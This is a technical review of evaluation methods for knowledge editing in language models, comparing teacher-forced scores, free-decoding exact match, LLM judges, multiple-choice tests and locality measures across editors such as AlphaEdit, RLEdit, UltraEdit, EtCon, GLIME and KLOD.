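Gu and colleagues label the first column "exact match" with teacher forcing, and the formula in their appendix gives credit only for a complete answer. But if each of 1,000 answers scored either 0 or 1, the average would be a percentage with at most one decimal place, and the reported figure is 96.16. The score is more likely the usual match ratio.

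That makes it possible to estimate the causes of the drop from the first column to the second. If every gold answer had fewer than five tokens, as is typical, an answer with an error would lose at least a quarter of its credit. AlphaEdit lost 3.84% of all credit on Llama, so at most 15.4% of its answers contained an error and at least 84.6% were completely right. By the induction argument, greedy decoding from the same prompt would begin with the gold answer in all those cases. The free exact-match score is 78.0%, so at least 6.6 points of AlphaEdit's drop must come from something other than partial credit, such as text after the answer or a different prompt. The same calculation gives at least 1.9 points for RLEdit and 1.0 for UltraEdit. For those two, partial credit under teacher forcing could account for nearly the whole drop.

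### Why the judge and exact match disagree

Any competent judge should accept a response that consists only of the gold answer, and it can also accept correct answers in other words. If the judge and the exact-match program scored the same text, the judge's score should therefore be at least as high. RLEdit's judged score on Llama is 13.6 points lower, so for at least 13.6% of the questions the judge rejected a response although the exact-match program accepted one. Either the judge made many obvious mistakes, or it was given different text.

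It seems more likely that the two scores were based on different text. For the judged score, Gu and colleagues followed WILD's procedure, with its added instruction and uncut output. They don't specify where they cut the output for exact match, but the output can hardly match a short gold answer unless it ends or is cut soon after the answer. A response that gives the right name and then repeats it could therefore pass exact match and fail with the judge.

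The results for paraphrased questions also suggest that the prompts differed. On Llama, rewording the question lowers the exact-match scores of AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit by 10.2, 7.7 and 9.3 points, but lowers their judged scores by only 6.6, 0.5 and 4.6. If the judged runs had already placed an instruction around the original question, the prompt was already less familiar, and rewording the question would lower the scores little further. The added instruction, along with the longer output, may therefore explain part of RLEdit's low judged score.

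AlphaEdit on Llama scores 6.4 points higher with the judge than with exact match. The obvious reason is that a model trained to follow instructions tends to reply in a sentence, which exact match rejects and a judge can accept. The unedited Llama gains almost 16 points from the same change of scoring.

The pattern reverses on Qwen, where the judge scores AlphaEdit about 10 points lower than exact match does and UltraEdit 8 points higher. So the judge doesn't favour one editor's method. The difference depends on how a particular model writes after a particular editor has altered it, and adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it. Gu and colleagues print none of the judged responses, which would have shown whether RLEdit's model repeats itself, adds false statements or gives a different answer. Running both metrics on the same saved outputs would separate the effect of the metric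 from the effects of prompt and length.

### How far to trust a judge

Unlike any token comparison, an LLM judge can both accept a correct answer worded differently and notice when the model contradicts itself later in the reply. Yang and colleagues say they used one partly because such judges are well regarded in question answering, and they report that in their own check, the judge agreed with human raters better than exact match did.

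Gu and colleagues are less confident. They object that a judge's verdicts are very sensitive to the wording of its instructions. A tester who deleted WILD's one-line rule about repetition, for example, might get a noticeably higher score for the same responses. This is a reason to publish the instructions and keep them fixed, and Gu and colleagues reused WILD's almost word for word. But they don't name the judge model, which matters at least as much. Pohl and colleagues found that a small judge can make far more mistakes than a larger one.

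Cost is another objection. Gu and colleagues timed each kind of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.05 |
| Choice between two answers | 0.88 |
| Exact match on free output | 1.82 |
| Model judge | 651.33 |

Gu and colleagues' run of the judge would have taken about six and a half minutes, because it sent 100 requests at a time. Their figure of almost eleven hours, some 360 times as long as exact match, was calculated as if the requests had gone out one by one. The requests still cost money, but waiting time is not a serious obstacle for a test of this size.

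They also argue that a judge becomes biased when an answer of fewer than five tokens appears within up to 512 tokens of text. The study they cite, by Lin Shi and colleagues, is about position bias, which means favouring a response because of its place among those being compared. WILD's judge grades one response at a time, so that bias can't arise. A judge could still miss a short answer in a long text, or accept an early mistake because the right name appears later. But a model that writes 512 tokens in reply to "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?" has given a bad answer, and a low mark for it needn't be bias. Only human ratings of the same long responses could show which verdicts are wrong.

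Yang and colleagues' check with human raters addresses these doubts, but they give no rate of agreement. Their statement supports choosing a judge over exact match, but readers can't tell from it how many points of a judged score might be error, or whether the errors affect all editors equally. Small differences are the least trustworthy. *The Progress Illusion* (2025), a study of how researchers validate model judges, found that the judges' correlation with human ratings is worryingly low when the systems being compared perform about equally well. RLEdit's judged lead of 2.3 points over UltraEdit is a difference of that kind.

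### Making the model choose

Gu and colleagues have a further objection, which also applies to exact match. Both metrics assess only the model's reply to a question, and a model might give the new answer there while still treating the old one as true. Xie, Cao and colleagues had already raised a related problem, "superficial editing", in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025).

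To look for it, Gu and colleagues first ask the unedited model each question and record its answer. After the edit, they ask the model the same question and tell it to reply with one letter, A for its own old answer or B for the gold answer. A second version adds option C, for "uncertain". They call the test the Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question. Under CounterFact's multiple-choice rule, by contrast, the model never sees the two answers together.

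In one example from Gu and colleagues, the model is asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to. The unedited model answered "New Gods", and the edit was supposed to change this to "DC Universe". The edited model writes "DC Universe" when asked directly, but chooses "New Gods" when shown both answers. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model produces the gold answer in free output, as measured by exact match, but fails to select it. They call the opposite case, in which the model selects the answer but can't produce it, a surface failure.

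The next table gives the share of questions on which the Llama model chose the gold answer, with its exact-match score for comparison:

| Editor | Wrote the gold answer | Chose the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit's model chooses the new answer about as often as it writes it. RLEdit's and UltraEdit's models write it far more often than they choose it, and UltraEdit's is only 3.6 points ahead of the unedited model. Gu and colleagues state that both fall below the unedited model and choose "uncertain" much more often. This contradicts the figures unless it refers only to the three-option version, and they don't specify which version the figures come from.

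If both columns cover the same questions, they put lower and upper bounds on the rate of surface compliance. RLEdit's model wrote the gold answer on 72.5% of the questions and chose it on 41.9%, so it must have shown surface compliance on at least 30.6%. UltraEdit's minimum is 21.2%. AlphaEdit's minimum is zero and its maximum is 20.6%, the share of questions on which its model failed to choose the gold answer.

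Gu and colleagues compare the choices with the mean of the three older scores, which is 75.0% for RLEdit and 68.3% for UltraEdit. This makes the gap look wider because the mean includes the teacher-forced score. When the choices are compared with exact match on free output instead, UltraEdit's gap shrinks from 31 points to 21, and AlphaEdit's disappears.

They also measured how strongly each edited model prefers the new answer when it sees only the question. For a question $x$ with gold answer $y$ and old answer $y^{\text{old}}$, the likelihood margin is

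$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P_{\theta'}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\theta'}(y^{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

The mean margin on Llama is 14.40 for AlphaEdit, 8.17 for RLEdit and 2.95 for UltraEdit. If these are natural logarithms, RLEdit makes the gold answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one on a typical question ($e^{8.17}$), and UltraEdit about 19 times. Yet RLEdit's model selects the gold answer less than half the time. Gu and colleagues conclude that even a large shift in probability doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the new fact.

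### What a wrong choice means

The same results could also mean that RLEdit installed the fact in a form that works only when the model has to write out the answer. The edit raised the probability of "DC" and "Universe" after a question about Superman. In the choice test, the correct output is "B", which was not part of the edit, and the model has to read the options to connect that letter to the answer.

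Some results suggest that the format alone is not to blame. AlphaEdit's edits also have names as targets, yet they carry over to the letters with no apparent loss. The models can also handle the format. When Gu and colleagues put a passage of about 60 words supporting the gold answer before the question, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time, and all three edited models chose it at least as often. General damage from editing is also a poor explanation, since AlphaEdit disturbed the probabilities of unrelated answers the most and its scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as edits accumulated.

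The unedited model's results cast doubt on the idea that the choice test reveals what a model believes. Gu and colleagues kept only questions on which this model repeated its answer after reading a passage it had written itself, and they regard such answers as firm beliefs. Yet in the choice test the unedited model preferred the gold answer to its own on 33.7% of the questions. By the standard applied to the editors, this would mean it had failed to learn a third of its own firm beliefs. More likely, a model can sometimes recognise a right answer that it couldn't recall. If so, the choice test measures recognition as well as the effect of the edit, and most of the 37.3% for UltraEdit may have nothing to do with editing.

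Multiple-choice tests have their own problem, which is that even leading models can answer inconsistently when a question changes slightly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested for this in *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats for Large Language Model Evaluation*, using shuffled options, different option labels and true-or-false versions of the same questions. Gu and colleagues ran a similar check on the unedited Llama, averaging over three versions of the prompt. The order of the options made little difference. The model chose the gold answer 40.7% of the time when it came first and 38.4% when it came second, but adding the "uncertain" option raised those figures to 50.0% and 51.3%. A third option should normally take choices away from the other two, so either the layout affects the model's answers or the percentages leave out the "uncertain" replies.

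They report no such check for the edited models, where it matters more. In their standard template, the old answer is always A and the gold answer is always B, so an editor that made the model slightly more likely to answer "A" would appear to fail on many facts. Asking every question in both orders and counting only consistent choices would remove this doubt with little extra work.

Gu and colleagues also put passages that support the old answer before the question. AlphaEdit's model then chose the gold answer only 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4%. However, the model was instructed to use the given information, and the unedited model is just as easy to sway. The unedited model may have kept its own answer on up to 66.3% of the questions without a passage, but on at most 11.5% with a passage supporting the gold answer. A contrary passage overrides AlphaEdit's new facts about as readily as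 those the model learned in training, so the drop doesn't show that the edit was especially weak.

A further experiment provides better evidence that some edits stay on the surface. Starting from the models with 1,000 true answers, Gu and colleagues edited in 1,000 false ones for the same questions, then edited the true ones back in. These are the shares of choices that went to whatever answer the latest round had installed:

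| Editor | Round 1, true answers | Round 2, false answers | Round 3, true answers again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

In the second round, recognising the truth can't help the model choose the new answer. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the rate at which it chooses that answer drops to about 8%, so their edits seem to have very little influence on the choice. With AlphaEdit, the model still chooses the false answer more than half the time.

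No editor returns to its first-round level in the third round, and Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that conflicting edits leave lasting traces. But by then each model had been through 3,000 edits, and earlier experiments found that long sequences of edits damage models even when the edits don't contradict one another. Showing that the conflict caused the harm would require a control with 2,000 unrelated edits in between.

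The choice test therefore shows that many of RLEdit's and UltraEdit's edits don't carry over to a task in which knowing the fact ought to be enough. This is a defect for anyone who needs the edited model to do more than repeat an answer. But the likelihood margins point to a strong change in the weights, so the failures don't show that the fact is absent from them. Whether the model has "learned" the fact depends on how many other uses of it also fail, which can't be determined from one test format.

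The difference may even come from which layers each editor changed. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama, whereas RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. A change in an early layer can affect everything that later layers compute about Superman, including which option fits, while a change in a later layer may act more directly on the words of the reply. Running UltraEdit on AlphaEdit's layers would test this explanation.

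## What an unedited model scores, and tests of locality

Under teacher forcing, even an unedited model gets a substantial score. One sign of this in the WILD experiments was that GRACE kept a match ratio of 41.2% with the instruction in the prompt, although its corrections had probably stopped working. Liu and colleagues measured the effect directly in their January 2026 study of locality tests.

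### Credit for questions the model gets wrong

Liu and colleagues had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct freely answer 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, rated only 33% of the responses as agreeing with the dataset's reference answers. Liu and colleagues scored the model separately on the questions where the response agreed and those where it didn't, using both the teacher-forced match ratio and a strict rule that requires every token of the reference answer to match.

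| Judge's verdict on the free response | Share of questions | Match ratio | Every token right |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with the reference | 33% | 40.6% | 0.5% |
| disagrees with the reference | 67% | 37.6% | 0.0% |

Under teacher forcing, the model scored only three points higher when it knew the answer. About 25 of its 38.6 points overall, or nearly two thirds, came from questions on which it disagreed with the reference.

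Liu and colleagues attribute this to word sequences inside the answers, as in the "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" example. The strict scores fit this explanation. Almost no answer was right at every position, so nearly all of the match ratio comes from answers that were only partly right.

The split between the two groups doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from ignorance, though, because a model that names the wrong actor may still rank the right one second. A tester could isolate the credit that comes from the answer's own wording by attaching each reference answer to an unrelated question and recomputing the match ratio. Liu and colleagues don't report such a control.

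The strict rule instead rejects too many answers, passing only 0.5% of the questions on which the judge found agreement. It fails any full-sentence reply that doesn't begin with the reference answer. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished statements, which are more likely to get a bare answer, but the rule still passed only 35.7% of the responses that the judge accepted there.

CounterFact's usual multiple-choice rule is far more lenient. The unedited model gave the reference answer a higher probability than the false alternative on 81.2% of the questions where its own response disagreed with the reference. Fluent wording may explain part of this, but a model can also give the true answer a higher probability than one particular false answer without ranking it above all others.

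### Subtracting the floor

Any editor starts from the unedited model's score. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* reports that unedited GPT-J scores 27.8% on zsRE under teacher forcing and 6.6% when the answer has to appear in free text. For unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* reports 45.74% under teacher forcing and 18.10% by exact match on free output.

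The unedited model's score also varies between papers that use the same dataset and scoring. For Llama-3 on zsRE's edit questions, *KLOD* reports 26.0%, Fang and colleagues 37.0% and Liu and colleagues 38.1%. A researcher therefore has to measure it on the same questions and prompts as the edited model, rather than take it from another paper.

One way to use the floor is to report how much of the possible improvement an editor achieved. If $s_0$ is the unedited model's score and $s_1$ the edited model's, both in per cent, then

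$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

UltraEdit's results on Llama-3 in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* work out as follows:

| | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free output | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| After UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| Gain in points | 44.1 | 40.4 | 22.6 |
| Share of possible gain | 81% | 49% | 34% |

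The unedited model already earned just over half of UltraEdit's teacher-forced score. UltraEdit's judged score of 56.6% overstates the effect of editing, which closed only about a third of the gap between the unedited model's judged score and 100%. The gain in points is nearly the same under teacher forcing and exact match, but it is a larger share of the possible gain under teacher forcing. A perfect editor could gain only 54.3 points under teacher forcing, compared with 81.9 by exact match.

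A high floor can also hide a real effect. On MQuAKE with GPT-J, MEMIT scores 21.1% by the teacher-forced match ratio, only 0.7 points above the unedited model's 20.4%. When the answer has to appear in free text, MEMIT's score is lower, at 15.3%, but its gain is 10.3 points because the unedited model scores only 5.0%.

Subtracting average scores gives only the net gain, because answers that the edits spoil cancel out some of those they correct. On QAEdit, Yang and colleagues avoided this by scoring reliability only on questions that the unedited model got wrong. With this filter, the unedited model should score close to zero under WILD, but not under teacher forcing, where Liu and colleagues' model scored 37.6% on such questions.

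### Preserving the truth or preserving the model

The floor causes more trouble in tests of locality, where an edit is supposed to change nothing. A tester can compare the edited model's answers either with the dataset's reference answers or with the model's own answers before the edit. Suppose the unedited model names the wrong actor as Desmond Doss's father, and the edited model names a different wrong actor. Both answers score zero against the reference, so the score doesn't show the change. If the edited model instead gives the right name, the score rises, even though the edit has changed an answer it should have left alone.

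*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* reports such an increase for RLEdit, which raises the teacher-forced locality score on Llama-3 from 38.2% to 49.2%. On free output the score falls slightly, from 16.2% to 14.2% by exact match and from 44.4% to 41.0% with the judge.

*KLOD* defines locality as preservation of the model's earlier predictions, so the unedited model scores 100%. After 3,000 edits on zsRE, AlphaEdit's model keeps 36.1% of those predictions. In the results of Fang and colleagues, AlphaEdit's reference-based score on Llama-3 rises from 31.9% to 32.6%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the first result suggests that nearly two thirds of the predictions changed, while the second shows no harm.

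### Locality under synthetic evaluation and WILD

Yang and colleagues scored locality under both of their frameworks. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, scores 100% in almost every case. An unchanged model would be very unlikely to match every reference answer, so they probably compared each edited model's outputs with the same model's outputs before the edit.

Single edits did little damage in most cases. On QAEdit, locality is at least 91.7% under synthetic evaluation for every editor and model. Under WILD it is at least 84.8%, except for FT-M on Llama-3-8b, which scores 61.0%. On CounterFact, the same combination scores only 24.3% under synthetic evaluation and 13.8% under WILD, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a single edit generally has little impact doesn't hold for it.

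After 1,000 edits in sequence the picture is much worse. The figures below are averages over the three models, in per cent:

| Editor | QAEdit, synthetic | QAEdit, WILD | zsRE, synthetic | zsRE, WILD | CounterFact, synthetic | CounterFact, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 54.4 | 9.7 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 50.5 |
| FT-M | 37.3 | 9.3 | 50.4 | 7.5 | 15.9 | 3.1 |
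| ROME | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| MEMIT | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

MEND scored at or near zero. Yang and colleagues report an average locality of 21.3% for QAEdit under WILD, but GRACE accounts for most of that. The other editors average about 4%.

ROME and MEMIT fail under either scoring method. The choice matters more for FT-M, whose score on zsRE drops from about half to 7.5%. WISE keeps nearly all its answers to unrelated questions after edits from zsRE but very few after edits from QAEdit, even though QAEdit takes its unrelated questions from zsRE. Its router may separate those questions more easily from zsRE's edits than from QAEdit's. On CounterFact, WISE scores higher under WILD, possibly because the added instruction makes the router less likely to use the edited memory.

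### Why free decoding is not enough

For reliability, letting the model write its own answer removes the credit that the fed-in tokens provide. For locality it leaves two problems.

If the tester compares the free answer with a reference, the edited model can't lose points on questions that the unedited model got wrong, which made up two thirds of Liu and colleagues' sample. Replacing exact match with a judge doesn't change this. Keeping only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly would make losses visible, but would discard most of the test set.

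If a locality test requires the model's free answer to match its earlier answer exactly, harmless rewording counts as a failure. A model that used to write "Hugo Weaving played him" and now writes "The actor was Hugo Weaving" has kept the fact but fails the test. Some of FT-M's low locality under WILD could come from such rewording, depending on how Yang and colleagues compared the responses.

A judge could check whether two responses agree in substance, but greedy decoding also hides changes in probability that don't alter the output. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Hugo" from 90% to 40%, and the next most probable token has 35%. The model still writes "Hugo", but even a small additional change could lead it to write something else.

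### Comparing probabilities before and after

Liu and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities themselves. They give the question to the model before and after editing and look only at the prediction for the first token after the question, where no gold tokens can leak in.

Their first measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a question $q$,

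$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q) = \sum_{v \in V} P_{\theta}(v \mid q)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta}(v \mid q)}{P_{\theta'}(v \mid q)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters before the edit. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit. The second measure is easier to read. If $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap} = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta')|}{k}$$

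With $k = 5$, a model that keeps four of its five most probable tokens scores 80%.

Liu and colleagues tested the measures by varying $\lambda$, a setting in MEMIT that controls how strongly the editor protects other knowledge. MEMIT minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2$, where $\Delta$ is the weight change and the $k_j$ are keys of facts to preserve, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger protection. They made 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch for each of five values of $\lambda$, including the usual 15,000.

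| $\lambda$ | Match ratio with reference | Every token right | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 38.5% | 0.2% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 0.6% | 0.046 | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 3.6% | 0.448 | 56.0% | 76.5% |
| 15,000 | 43.4% | 5.2% | 0.659 | 43.6% | 70.3% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 4.6% | 0.761 | 38.4% | 66.8% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 4.8% | 1.032 | 29.4% | 59.7% |

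As protection weakens, the KL divergence rises and the overlaps fall at every step. The teacher-forced match ratio changes by less than five points and never drops below the unedited model's score. Liu and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match perfectly. The new measures reach 1.00 and the match ratio 0.60, but Liu and colleagues report these values without their sign. The match ratio mostly moves the wrong way here, with higher locality scores for edits that disturb the model more.

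A possible reason, based on the column for fully correct answers, is that thousands of edits with short targets teach the model to start with a bare name, which earns credit on unrelated questions too. Comparisons between editors show a similar pattern. PMET, a variant of MEMIT, has a higher match ratio than MEMIT on the zsRE locality questions (47.8% against 43.3%) but a much lower top-1 overlap (13.1% against 46.0%).

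This explanation also limits what the new measures can show. If an edited model begins with "Hugo" where it used to begin with "The", top-1 overlap counts a loss even if both responses name the same actor. With the usual $\lambda$, MEMIT's overlap is 76.8% on CounterFact, whose prompts already call for a bare answer, and much lower on zsRE. Part of this difference may come from a change in style rather than knowledge.

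The close match with $\lambda$ is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalty limits how much the edit can change the model's internal values for other facts, so a measure of changed output should follow it almost by design. The match was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with zsRE, where the KL divergence had a correlation of only 0.73, although the overlaps still reached 1.00. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ doesn't fully determine locality, and that the first prediction can't capture everything in a longer response.

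*KLOD* measures the divergence at the answer positions as well. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average divergence at these positions on unrelated prompts is 1.13 for KLOD and 4.81 for AlphaEdit. This measurement covers more than the first token of the answer, but the later positions again depend on a supplied answer.

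## Editors proposed since the critique

Since mid-2025, several groups have proposed editors meant to work when the model writes its own answer. Checking whether an editor closes the gap between teacher-forced and free-decoding scores requires both scores for the same edits. Some papers report only one. Others report both but also change the prompt, so the gap again has more than one cause.

### Practising the answer after the edit

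In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch between teacher-forced editing and free decoding leaves edited facts stored but unused. Their method edits the model, then trains it by having it generate answers, a step they call consolidation.

For the edit, they have the unedited model write out a line of reasoning towards the new answer, and they train it on the reasoning and the answer together. The training changes one matrix in each of five layers and limits the size of each change. For a target token $y_t$, it raises the ratio

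$$r_t = \frac{P_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model as it was just before the edit. The loss stops rewarding any increase once $r_t$ reaches 1.6. A token that starts at 1% therefore gets no further push beyond 1.6% while the reference model stays the same.

Consolidation uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight free answers to each edited question, and a program gives each answer the reward

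$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cleanliness}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{consistency}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight answers are right and all eight are otherwise faultless, the right answers get 1.0 and the wrong ones get 0.3. The average is 0.475, so training makes the right answers more likely. If all eight are wrong in the same way, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

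Two parts of the reward, cleanliness and consistency, address the kind of surplus text that WILD penalises. In one example, the edit makes Fernando Santos, the Portuguese football manager, a citizen of the United States. A model trained without the cleanliness reward named both the United States and Portugal. A model trained without the consistency reward named the United States, then changed its answer to Portugal in the same line. On CounterFact, removing the cleanliness reward lowered reliability from 67.1% to 56.1%, and removing the consistency reward lowered it to 51.6%.

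Li and colleagues test with free decoding only. They ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, let it write until it stops, and have GPT-4.1 judge the final answer in the light of the whole response. These are reliability scores in per cent, after 1,000 edits made one at a time:

| Model | Questions | Edited with | Before consolidation | After consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | no edit | 2.8 | 5.2 |
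| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | FT-M | 16.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | zsRE | AlphaEdit | 18.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CounterFact | EtCon's own edit | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QAEdit | FT-M | 14.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QAEdit | MMKE | 12.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QAEdit | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MMKE is an editor based on merging models. Most of EtCon's measured gain comes from consolidation, the practice that follows the edit. On CounterFact, the edit alone raises success from 0.6% to only 3.3%, and consolidation then raises it to 67.1%. On zsRE, however, practice without an edit hardly helps.

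The sampling probably explains why such a weak edit matters. If every sampled answer had a 0.6% chance of being right, only about 5% of questions would have a right answer among eight attempts. At 3.3%, about 24% would, which gives training much more to reward. The Qwen model edited with AlphaEdit had collapsed before consolidation, so it produced nothing to reward.

With both stages, EtCon's reliability ranges from 59.6% to 75.1% across the two models and three datasets, so at least about a quarter of the edits still fail. The paper claims gains in reliability and generalization of 35% to 50% over strong baselines, but EtCon's lead in reliability varies from 6 points over AlphaEdit (CounterFact, Llama) to 60 points over FT-M (QAEdit, Qwen). After 3,000 edits on zsRE, the success rate on Llama falls from 73.5% to 58.2%.

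The comparison also favours EtCon because its model was trained to reason before answering on the same questions used in the reliability test, whereas models edited with FT-M or AlphaEdit, before consolidation, have learned only to give a bare answer. The scores on paraphrases, from 43.2% to 63.1%, are better evidence that the training carries over. Consolidation is also slow. Fifteen training steps took about an hour, so the full 100 would take almost seven hours on eight high-end graphics cards.

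### Preference training and a different prompt

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* presents an editor called GLIME, which takes a less direct route. Alongside each edit it trains the model on a pair of replies to some unrelated user question, such as how to treat premature graying. With $u$ for the question, $y^+$ for the preferred reply and $y^-$ for the other, the extra loss is

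$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\log P_{\theta'}(y^+ \mid u) - \log P_{\theta'}(y^- \mid u)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Both replies come from a dataset, so the model writes nothing itself during this training. The loss is supposed to keep it replying normally while the edits pull it towards short targets. GLIME also rehearses a few earlier edits at each step, and removes from each update the directions that earlier edits used.

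The paper credits preference training with reducing the gap between the two kinds of scoring, but its ablation results for reliability give this little support. On MQuAKE with Llama, removing the preference loss lowers free-decoding reliability only from 83.0% to 82.6%, while removing the rehearsal lowers it to 65.7%. Preference training matters much more for other uses of the fact. Without it, the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers with the new fact drops from 63.3% to 1.4%.

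GLIME and AlphaEdit are the two strongest of the seven editors in the comparison. The reliability scores, in per cent, are:

| Model | Questions | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, free decoding | GLIME, teacher forcing | GLIME, free decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MQuAKE | 91.2 | 60.4 | 93.7 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | zsRE | 88.2 | 53.8 | 91.5 | 67.0 |
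| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MQuAKE | 98.6 | 20.1 | 95.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | zsRE | 98.4 | 35.4 | 94.8 | 41.7 |

On Qwen, the ranking reverses between teacher forcing and free decoding, so a reader who saw only the teacher-forced scores would pick the wrong editor. AlphaEdit leads by about three points on both datasets under teacher forcing, but in free decoding it trails by 57 points on MQuAKE and 6 on zsRE. GRACE and FT-L also swap places on three of the four combinations of model and dataset, counting one that involves a tie. GLIME narrows the gap but still loses 53 points on Qwen with zsRE.

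The free-decoding score is lenient. The model writes at most 16 tokens, and the answer counts as right if it contains the gold text. For GLIME on MQuAKE with Llama, the score fell from 83.0% to 77.5% when GPT-4o judged the responses instead of text matching. The table of sample outputs is stricter than the main score, since it marks WISE's response "Canada Canada Canada Canada Canada" as wrong even though it contains the gold answer, "Canada".

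Surplus text therefore can't explain AlphaEdit's fall on Qwen, and neither can feeding the model the gold answer during scoring. If no MQuAKE answer has more than four tokens, a match ratio of 98.6% means that at most 5.6% of the answers contain an error. By the induction argument, greedy decoding from the same prompt would then begin with the gold answer at least 94.4% of the time. The observed score is 20.1%, so at least 74 points of the 78.5-point drop must have another cause. The obvious candidate is the prompt. The researchers edit with bare text such as "jazz was created in the country of", but for free decoding they add the words "Question:" and "Answer:" and wrap everything in the model's chat format.

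An example from Llama suggests how the edits fail in the chat format. The edit makes the film director Frank R. Strayer a Canadian, but in that format AlphaEdit's model replies that it has no information about him. An assistant might well reply that way, but it would be an odd way to finish the sentence "Frank R. Strayer is a citizen of". The paper attributes AlphaEdit's drop to the difference between teacher forcing and generation, but most of the drop on Qwen is better evidence that AlphaEdit's edits depend on the original prompt. A teacher-forced test in the chat format could also have revealed this dependence.

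### Fine-tuning editors that score almost 100%

Yang and colleagues introduced LocFT-BF in the paper where they showed that FT-M's training schedule had hurt its performance. LocFT-BF uses the better schedule and changes a small, carefully chosen part of the model. They report that it handles 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters. OVERTONE, another fine-tuning editor, is designed to keep the model from overfitting some answer tokens more than others.

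KLOD builds on LocFT-BF and changes what the training rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the gold token's probability towards 100%, and it doesn't matter to the loss which other tokens give way. KLOD stops pushing at a threshold $\alpha$, usually 85%. If $p_t$ is the probability of the gold token at answer position $t$, the editing loss there is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

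A second term preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. If "Google" was three times as probable as "Microsoft" before an edit that installs "Apple", it should still be three times as probable afterwards, though both are less probable than before. A third term preserves the model's predictions inside the prompt.

Any threshold above 50% is enough for greedy decoding, because the gold token is then the most probable one. With sampling, a three-token answer with exactly 85% probability at each position would come out in full only about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$).

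*KLOD* uses the teacher-forced match ratio as its main measure and adds a free-decoding check on 500 of its 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the check, the model receives the same prompts and writes up to 32 tokens by greedy decoding. The program cuts the text at the first full stop or line break, ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and requires an exact match. The results, in per cent, with teacher forcing on all 3,000 edits and free decoding on the 500, are:

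| Editor | Reliability, teacher forcing | Reliability, free decoding | Generalization, teacher forcing | Generalization, free decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 66.6 | 59.4 | 52.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 99.8 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| OVERTONE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 58.1 | 56.4 |
| KLOD, threshold 85% | 99.7 | 99.6 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
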